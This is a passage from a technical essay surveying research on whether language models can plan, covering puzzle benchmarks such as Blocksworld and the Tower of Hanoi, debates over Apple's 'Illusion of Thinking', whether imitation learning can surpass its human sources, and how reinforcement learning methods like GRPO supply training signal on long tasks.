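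A model that doesn't recognise a puzzle by name may still find a repeating pattern in the rules and follow it like a recipe. Corrêa and colleagues note that models did especially well on puzzles with repetitive solutions, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by first putting every block on the table. Puzzles that a bad move can make unsolvable are a better test of whether a model can look ahead. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can't pull one back out of a corner, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 problems with ordinary names and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Floortile, where robots painting a floor can't cross wet tiles and may block their own way, Gemini solved 25 and Scorpion Maidu solved 21, though Gemini solved only 18 with random names. These results suggest that Gemini can solve at least some problems that require looking ahead, but less reliably than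 those where it can follow a pattern.

Weaker models still depend heavily on wording. Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing more and more of the names. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names and 40% with every name replaced. The sample is small, but each problem's rules and shortest solution stayed the same, so the added difficulty came from the wording.

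### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A second way to test for planning is to keep the rules fixed and make the puzzle bigger. A solver that has found a general method should be able to extend it to the bigger puzzle, unlike one that remembers small examples. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) ran this test on reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, using four puzzles and increasing the size of each.

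The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but models began to fail at around eight, which need 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, although the solution takes 11 moves.

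On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to about zero as the puzzles became more complex. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or for a checker-jumping puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

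Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. Lawsen also argued that long answers ran into output limits. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a complete answer for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available. Several models were highly accurate when asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

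The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version. The output limit explains less, because a full answer for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, well within the limit. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models were cutting their answers short before reaching the limit. But in the revised paper's results for eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and stopping early would not cause a wrong move.

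Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the model still struggled from about eight disks. On River Crossing, the number of moves was a poor guide to how hard a puzzle was. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves, and had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

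What remains of Apple's result is mostly about carrying out a method reliably. The standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, so there is nothing to compare and no need to backtrack. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got small models through the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate model call that saw only what it needed for that step, and sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong rival, the vote is right with probability

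1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99% and k at 4, a vote picks the wrong move about once in 96 million moves. The method works only because the researchers had already divided the task into steps. The result shows that models can carry out a plan reliably, but they did not have to find the plan themselves.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found sharp drops in accuracy in newer models too, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Across the nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They take abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to degrade gradually. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would also fail abruptly, whatever its method. It would succeed 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten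 and 2% with twelve, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

One of Apple's findings is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate would not make early moves harder in a bigger puzzle. Zhao's experiment with chains of sums showed the same pattern, and much of the extra difficulty there came from the longer prompt.

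### When the best next step is a trap

The studies above mostly judge finished plans, but *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual decisions. It argues that a language model reasoning step by step chooses whatever looks best now, and that this is different from planning. Stacking B on C at the start of the three-block puzzle is a mistake of this kind.

Their main tests used questions that a system answers by moving through a network of facts. To find the country where a novel's author was born, for example, it might go from the novel to its author, then to the author's town of birth, then to the country. To ensure that the necessary information was available, the researchers supplied a part of the network that contained a route to the answer. They kept the model and the scoring the same and changed only how the system chose its next step.

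The single-step method took the option with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several of the best-scoring partial routes. Lookahead followed each option a little further before choosing. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulated several routes, by default up to three steps deep, and had a language model judge each one as a whole. It used those judgements to revise its estimate of each possible first step, took only the best first step, and planned again from there.

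The researchers also built traps, which were steps with a high immediate score that led away from the answer.

| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that chose the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step at which the first error came | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Runs that recovered after a first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

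Considering more options didn't help a system avoid traps if it still scored them by how good they looked immediately. Beam search fell into more traps than the single-step method. When the researchers forced every method to take the correct first step, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced the trap, all failed. Much of the damage therefore came from the first decision. Even with FLARE, about 70% of runs did not recover from their first error.

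Lookahead also improved the final answers. On ComplexWebQuestions, the hardest of the three question sets, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with the single-step method to 71.8% with FLARE. The averages cover LLaMA 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each in two scaffolds. In one scaffold, the smaller LLaMA with FLARE scored 73.9%, against 68.6% for GPT-4o with the single-step method. In the other, they scored 58.1% and 58.2% respectively.

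Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. If a scoring rule prefers action a to action b, one can design a situation in which a leads to nothing and b leads to a reward of any size. Beam search fails in the same way if there are more tempting dead ends than it has room to keep. Looking one step ahead solves these particular cases, but limited lookahead has its own worst case. If a task has H steps, the system looks k steps ahead, and the largest reward for one step is R, the loss can be at least

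R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A system that looks three steps ahead in a 41-step task can miss ten such rewards, because each one lies just beyond what it considers.

The proof is sound, but it allows for scores that contain no information about the future. Scores can contain such information, just as an experienced chess player's first impression of a move reflects how similar moves turned out. If a score fully reflected later results, always taking the highest-scoring action would be the best policy. The proof therefore can't establish that language models don't plan. Whether they do depends on how much foresight their choices contain, which only experiments can measure.

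### Does this apply to the strongest models of late 2026?

The main experiments used models released in 2024, none of them trained to reason at length before answering. The strongest models of late 2026 are reasoning models. Before acting, they can write out several options, work through where each one leads and revise their choice, so they can do some lookahead in their own text.

One of the paper's comparisons suggests that this makes a big difference. In ALFWorld, a test of simulated household tasks, an ordinary agent that alternated between reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3% of the time. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without external search. Wang, Wu and colleagues classify that model as having partial lookahead, but they also argue that better step-by-step reasoning can't produce coherent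 long-term planning, even when it comes from reinforcement learning. The difference of 0.4 percentage points between that model and the agent with FLARE is little support for their argument. Corrêa and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no search program to help it, are further evidence against the strong version of the claim.

The weaker version may still hold. A model that can plan when asked may fail to do so while it is acting. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in two forms. In one, the model had to write a complete plan in advance. In the other, it acted through a scaffold and could inspect the state at any time, but any forbidden action ended the attempt. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks by planning in advance and only 40% by acting.

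The acting version should not have been harder, because an agent could have read the task, written the same plan and then carried it out. The researchers proved that the budget allowed this if the plan was not too long. Instead, agents changed the state far more often than they checked it, and most failed attempts ended with a forbidden action. They also recognised impossible tasks less than 10% of the time. One of the models was the inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the results may not carry over to the best current systems. Running the same comparison on those systems, and adding the trap and recovery tests, would answer the question more directly.

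### Signs of lookahead inside networks

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Activity associated with "rabbit" appeared at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", the line ended in "green". The intended last word therefore influenced the words leading up to it.

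Jenner and colleagues found something similar in chess, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the program's usual search. In positions chosen for their tactics, disturbing the network's activity on the square of a good later move made the network much less likely to choose the right current move. A simple classifier predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

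These experiments show that a network trained to predict the next token or move can also take account of later ones. But the lookahead they found is short, with the rhyme less than a line away, and the chess network had learned from a huge number of games with the same rules. Neither result shows that a language model can keep comparing alternatives over hundreds of steps. A model that does so probably also relies on its written reasoning.

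### When the rules are known

For problems with stated rules, the novelty claim is much weaker than it was in 2024. Disguising a simple puzzle removed nearly all of GPT-4's ability to solve it, whereas disguising much harder puzzles reduced the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by about 6%. This improvement between generations also counts against the scaling claim, if scaling includes training models to reason.

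Search programs still have clear advantages. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but classical planners remain far ahead at finding the shortest one. They are also much cheaper. In the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, a planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 Blocksworld problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem. In practice, a model can translate a problem into formal rules and run such a program as a tool, so it doesn't need to plan better than the program does.

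That only works if someone can write the rules down. The owner of the small firm can list the actions available in March, such as finding a new supplier or cutting prices, but has no table of their results. A planner could search through thousands of possible versions of the year and still choose badly, because it would be guessing what the competitor will do in June.

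## Can a system trained on human examples do what no human has shown it?

A planning program can solve a puzzle that nobody has solved before, because it needs only the rules. A system that learns by imitation needs examples, so it might seem unable to do better than the people who supplied them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a version of this view by imagining that no human had ever played the board game Go. Imitation would then be a hopeless way to build a Go player, because there would be no games to copy. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero would still play as well as it does now, because it never used human games.

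AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Given a position, its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure then runs the network many times to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. When the game ends, the rules determine who has won. Training moves the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

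Byrnes accepts that another network could easily copy a finished AlphaZero, but doubts that it could copy how AlphaZero improves. Suppose developers stopped AlphaZero at a chess rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and trained an ordinary network on records of its progress up to that point. Byrnes predicts that this network, with its weights fixed, could not continue the trend to 3,500, which is far beyond any human. A critic in the same discussion agrees about current methods, but thinks a future imitator might manage it if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero. Much of its information would then come from those games rather than from the examples.

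The Go argument is strongest when a system has no examples. This is rarely true of language models, because their training data includes writing about thousands of other games and a great deal of general advice on strategy. It is harder to say how far a system can go beyond the examples it has.

### Copying an idea and arriving at it

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers on AI risk, argued about this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from originating it, which includes independently reinventing an idea that someone else already had. For example, he says children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word "chair" to the concept. He says language models do not learn that way.

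Benson-Tilsen also doubts that a model can learn to have ideas from text, because text records so little of the deliberation behind those ideas. A few mathematicians, such as Pólya and Hadamard, wrote about how they thought, but he regards them as exceptions and thinks that nobody could write down most of the process anyway.

Demski agreed with part of this. In his experience, models explained textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without mistakes, but made basic errors when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. He also agreed that a model trained only to predict human text is limited, at best, to what people can produce in large quantities. But he argued that later stages of training raise this limit. When people rate a model's answers, the limit becomes their ability to recognise a good answer, and they can often recognise one they could not have written.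 Reinforcement learning with automatic checks raises the limit further.

Demski then considered how much a model could achieve just by combining what people already know. If it could draw every conclusion that follows from existing knowledge, it would reach what he calls the deductive closure of that knowledge, and would answer most expert questions better than any expert. The inductive closure is a higher limit that also includes everything that can be inferred from patterns in the evidence.

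Demski cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues as evidence that models can already do a little of this. They trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write the function's code, which was not in the training examples. Demski concluded that models are "a little bit creative". Benson-Tilsen replied that the models had only attached a new label to elements they already had.

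That seems a fair description of this experiment. A model trained on a lot of code has already learned what functions look like and only has to find one that fits the data. But it did infer a fact it hadn't been given. The two men disagree about whether steps like this can add up to a new concept, and the experiment doesn't show whether they can.

### Averaging away mistakes

Chess provides clear evidence that an imitator can beat the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models learned only to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules or shown the board. The researchers rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

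The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The first model's gain is large, since a player rated 1,500 should score roughly 95% against one rated 1,000. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not do better than the players it learned from.

These gains depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks from a model's predictions. In the usual form, if the model gives a move probability p and the temperature is τ, the program picks that move with a chance proportional to

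p^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move with the probability the model assigns it. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move, so lowering the temperature works like taking a majority vote among the players the model imitates. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position, and the rest are split evenly among three blunders. A model that predicts these players perfectly will play the right move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 57% of the time at 0.5 and 99.7% of the time at 0.1.

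Zhang and colleagues proved that some change of this kind is necessary in their simplified setting. If k players contribute equally to every kind of position, and R₁ to Rₖ are their average scores, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 scores

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the imitator can't beat the best player. In the experiments, a temperature near 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the way weak players lose. They often play sensibly until one serious blunder, and different players blunder differently.

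Voting can't remove a mistake that most players share, which may be why the third model failed to improve. The stronger group's games were also less varied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the difference between 1,500- and 2,000-rated players in the same way. They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

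### Combining what different people know

A model can also do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an equal mix of the two, each scores 50%. If they wrote equal amounts on each subject, a model that copied their answers in proportion to how much each wrote on the subject would also score 50%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the model would score 74%.

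Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested both effects with simulated experts who wrote about a network of invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing got more than 80% right. In another test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and the model still became almost perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own specialities.

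In those tests, at least some experts knew each answer. The researchers then asked questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and the question would be where the company's founder was born. They trained a version of LLaMA 3.2 with a billion weights on the separate facts, which it learned almost perfectly. To show it how two-step questions work, they also gave it 80,000 examples that a single expert could answer.

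On questions that required two experts, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts, such as guessing a common answer of the right type. Its score had risen steadily as the researchers added examples of two-step questions. Writing the separate facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate answer raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that once the model has named the founder, some expert can answer each half of the problem.

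So a model can combine knowledge that no one person had, but it does this much less reliably than it recalls the separate facts. The study leaves out skill discovery, meaning the acquisition of a skill that none of the experts had.

### Do short skills add up to long plans?

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, studied whether models can build long plans from short ones. They trained their own models from scratch on artificial tasks, because researchers rarely know everything a commercial model has read.

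The tasks took place in three imaginary worlds, based on alchemy, farming and electronics. Each world had recipes for making items from other items. The model received a target, a set of starting materials and some items it didn't need, and had to combine materials in the right order within 20 steps. The recipes were not in the prompt, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The test tasks used familiar items in new combinations.

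Short tasks took one to five steps, middle ones six to eight, and long ones at least nine. The researchers varied how many demonstrations of each length they included in training. The table gives the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Demonstrations in training | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short, plus 5% of the middle ones | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
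| Short, plus 50% of the middle ones | 93.8% | 54.6% | 1.5% |
| Short and middle, plus 5% of the long ones | 91.3% | 47.3% | 11.5% |
| Short and middle, plus 50% of the long ones | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

The model trained only on short tasks failed almost completely on middle ones, though its training had included their parts. Small errors adding up can't explain this. On a single attempt, the model solved about 90% of short tasks, which averaged about three steps, so it got roughly 96.5% of steps right. At that accuracy per step, it would have solved about 78% of seven-step tasks, but it solved only 0.4% of middle tasks on a single attempt. Training on the steps was evidently not enough for the model to link them into a longer plan.

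A few demonstrations of the right length helped a great deal, especially on middle tasks, but the benefit hardly carried over to longer tasks. Even a model trained on all the short and middle demonstrations solved only 2.7% of long tasks in eight attempts. Adding 5% of the long demonstrations to that training data cut single-attempt success on middle tasks from 87.7% to 41.6%. Slightly more data should not do so much harm, so results may vary considerably between training runs, and small differences in the table probably mean little.

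Men and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the demonstrations. One taught the model to name the next materials directly, and the other taught it to write out how the recipes led from its materials to the target. To make a Star Elixir, for instance, the model would write that the recipe needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, that both are missing, and that a Ruby Matrix needs two other items. It would continue until it reached something it could make immediately.

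The written working raised single-attempt success from 89.5% to 98.9% on short tasks, by 39.3 percentage points on middle tasks, and by 45.8 points on long tasks. Models that named the materials directly learned faster at first but levelled off sooner. This fits the suspicion that training on human records suffers because those records often leave out the deliberation.

Flawed demonstrations, which skipped the working and picked unsuitable materials, greatly reduced the model's success. When all the demonstrations were good, its average single-attempt success across the three task lengths was 79.3%. This fell to 26.1% with an equal mix of good and flawed demonstrations, and to 15.2% with twice as many flawed ones as good ones. The drop was largest on the longer tasks. With the equal mix, the model still solved 68.1% of short tasks, but only 9.3% of medium-length ones and 0.9% of long ones.

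The chess models had also learned from flawed play, yet they improved on it. This may be because chess players blunder in different ways, so no single mistake is common enough to outweigh the better moves. In the recipe experiment, at least half of the demonstrations in these mixtures had the same flaw of skipping the working. The models trained on the equal mix also seldom recovered from mistakes, even after further training. Very few of their successful runs contained a wrong step. Men and colleagues recommend adding demonstrations that start from an error, which is the kind of example DAgger supplied to driving programs.

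These models were trained only on recipes. A language model is also trained on long proofs, computer programs and instruction manuals, which may teach it how to combine steps in general. The experiment shows that imitating short skills does not automatically produce long plans, but it can't show how much varied text a model needs before imitation does produce them.

### Predicting what the writer did not know

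Yudkowsky's argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suggests another way past the bound. Besides the lists of prime numbers, he mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers. These texts record how the world responded to people's actions, as well as how people act. In principle, a model could learn from many such reports to forecast experiments better than the scientists who ran them, though it would still depend on which experiments people had chosen to run and write up.

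Yudkowsky also points out that predicting a person's mistakes is different from being prone to them. An actor can play a clumsy character without being clumsy. But a model that could avoid those mistakes might still reproduce them. If developers train a network to predict weak chess players' moves and then ask it for the most likely next move, it should make the same mistakes most of them make, even if it contains the information needed to find better moves.

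He goes further and calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that this compares nearly perfect prediction with living at an ordinary human standard. People don't perform their own tasks perfectly either. This objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that training continues to reward better prediction after a model reaches human level.

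But training rewards some abilities that a model can't learn in practice. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a piece of text but designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Training would reward a model for recovering the text from its hash, but no realistic amount of training would teach it how.

### What is left of the bound

An imitator can outperform the people it learned from, so the simple version of the bound is false. The chess models did this, and Abreu and colleagues' model answered questions that none of its experts could. The second result also shows that an imitator isn't strictly limited to the combinations people have shown it. Recombination can still fail badly when training contains few examples of it, as the recipe experiment showed, but more varied examples can reduce this weakness.

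A system that learns purely by imitation still can't supply information that is neither in its examples nor deducible from them. This limit is weaker than the Go argument suggests. If a model that had never seen Go could read the rules, everything about good play would follow from them in principle, so good play would lie within Demski's deductive closure. But deducing it would be difficult. AlphaZero needed millions of games, and a model that only reasoned in writing might never get close.

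It is less clear whether imitation can lead to new concepts. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes a test. Developers would remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training text, then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks to read. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, because he thinks models are good at using concepts from pretraining but bad at forming new ones. A commenter replied that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that make a new concept usable later. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. Removing all the relevant text would also be hard, since linear algebra appears throughout physics, statistics and computing.

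Even the remaining bound does not apply directly to the leading models of 2026, because their developers also train them on their own attempts. AlphaZero could go beyond human examples because the rules of the game determine who wins. Language models can learn in a similar way when a program or a person can judge whether an attempt succeeded.

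## Does reinforcement learning supply what imitation leaves out?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it covers the situations that the model's mistakes lead to, which demonstrations leave out. But in its usual form, it works only if some of those attempts succeed.

### One training step

Suppose developers are training a model on maths problems with known answers, using a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes, say, 16 solutions to one problem. The solutions differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

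The program then scores each attempt against the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula as

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, A_i, is the attempt's advantage. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

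If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a larger effect. But if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that problem, however close some of the attempts came. The advantages are also zero if every attempt succeeds, but then there is little left to learn.

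For a problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time, the chance that 16 attempts contain at least one success is

1 − 0.999^16 ≈ 1.6%

On average, the program would need about 63 groups of attempts before one of them gave the model anything to learn from. Cai and colleagues point out that the problems a model can't yet solve are the most needed to extend its abilities but the least likely to produce a learning signal. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems even when correct attempts earn a reward.

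### Why long tasks are harder to learn from

Long tasks make successes rarer. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt.

| Steps in the task | Attempts that succeed | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.04% |

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, worked out what this does to training. If a task has n parts and the model completes each with probability p, the ratio of useful signal to random noise in each update is proportional to

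p^(n/2)

This is roughly because an attempt succeeds with probability p^n, so the average reward is p^n, while its random variation is about the square root of that. The number of attempts needed to average out the noise therefore grows exponentially with task length. In one of their simulations, the first success took more than 12 million attempts.

Each attempt at a long task also takes more computing time. A model might finish a maths problem in a minute and a software project in eight hours, yet each produces one reward. For the same computing time, maths problems could provide hundreds of times as many rewards.

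It is also unclear which decisions made an attempt succeed or fail. Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent makes 199 sensible decisions and then deletes the only backup, training discourages all 200. If an agent succeeds despite several foolish decisions, training encourages those too. Averaging over many attempts should eventually separate the good decisions from the bad, but developers can run the fewest attempts on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats assigning credit to individual decisions as the central technical problem in training for such tasks.

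### Getting a signal sooner

One remedy is a curriculum, in which developers choose problems that the model already solves occasionally and move to harder ones as it improves. Cai and colleagues combined this with worked solutions from a teacher. They sampled 256 solutions to each problem to find out what the model could solve. The teacher then wrote solutions to ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it had just failed to solve. The model trained on these before starting reinforcement learning, and the researchers repeated the process three times.

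They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on competition maths. Before the curriculum, the models failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed some they had previously solved, so the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350. On average, the curriculum raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

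The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the models also imitated a teacher. The starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models, a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, solved only 15% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, on a single attempt. The test may have cut off long answers, so some of the improvement could have come from the models giving shorter ones.

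Another remedy is to reward progress within an attempt, which researchers call a process reward. Fu and colleagues took a known solution and extracted its intermediate results, such as the lemmas in a proof. Their program split each attempt into parts and rewarded each part according to how many new intermediate results it reached. This could have encouraged a model to collect intermediate results without finishing, or to copy an inefficient route. To prevent that, the program counted every intermediate result as reached once the model got the final answer, so a model that found a different solution still earned the full reward. On maths problems that a model almost never solved, rewarding intermediate results led to progress, but rewarding only the final answer did not.

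The method lies between imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning. The model learns something close to copying if every token of the known solution counts as an intermediate result, and gets the usual single reward if only the final answer counts. More detailed credit can also mislead the model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that when there are few attempts, a rare action can get far too much credit because it happened to occur in a lucky one.

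A stronger model can also score the learner's own attempts. In on-policy distillation, the learner tries the task, and the stronger model, called the teacher, computes the probability it would have given each token the learner wrote. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher's probability was higher than the learner's, and less likely if it was lower. If the learner gave a token 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the signal is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. A long attempt can produce thousands of these signals instead of one for the whole attempt. The method is close to DAgger, with a model in place of the human demonstrator.

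Men and colleagues compared this distillation method with GRPO in their imaginary worlds of recipes. Distillation still worked on longer tasks and after worse pretraining, as long as the teacher was ideal. When the teacher knew different recipes from the learner, distillation could damage what the learner already knew without fully replacing it.

Self-play like AlphaZero's provides a training signal without a teacher, because one side can win even when both start out weak. It could help language models in the same way in contests with a clear winner, but most office work has no opponent and no rules that decide the result.

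Most of the other remedies depend on a known solution or a stronger model that can already do the task. They make reinforcement learning work on longer tasks by bringing back some imitation. A curriculum can work without a teacher, but it needs a series of tasks that lead gradually from what the model can do to what it can't. Developers can build such a series for programming or maths, but for a situation that is new to everyone, they would have to guess which easier tasks would prepare the model.

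### Does it create abilities or select them?

Even when reinforcement learning raises a model's scores, the model may only have become more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. To find out, researchers compare it with its base model, the version from before that training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the comparison using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

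1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test, and training gives it an 80% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 40%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model solves nearly all of them, while the trained model still solves only half.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in real models. They tested versions of Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 with 7 to 32 billion weights on maths, and related models on programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while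 the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The same crossover appeared in programming, where passing a whole set of tests by chance is very hard. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, increased the number of problems a model could solve. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly selects among solutions that the base model can already produce.

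For long tasks, however, selection can amount to a new ability. If training raises a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 0.003% to 37%. The base model could also produce a correct run, but it would need about 38,000 attempts on average, and someone would have to recognise the one that worked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small tasks it can already do, which lets it combine them into solutions it did not produce before.

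Mingjie Liu and colleagues disputed Yue's conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve if developers continue it for long enough and control it carefully.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later release, ProRL v2, and 19 other models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Each model and its base made eight attempts at each problem. Yang divided the change in score into three parts. Finishing is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit, reliability is the gain from being right more often after finishing, and reach is the gain on problems that the base finished all eight times but never got right. To calculate reach, Yang also subtracted the reverse case, in which only the base succeeded, because either model can miss a problem by bad luck.

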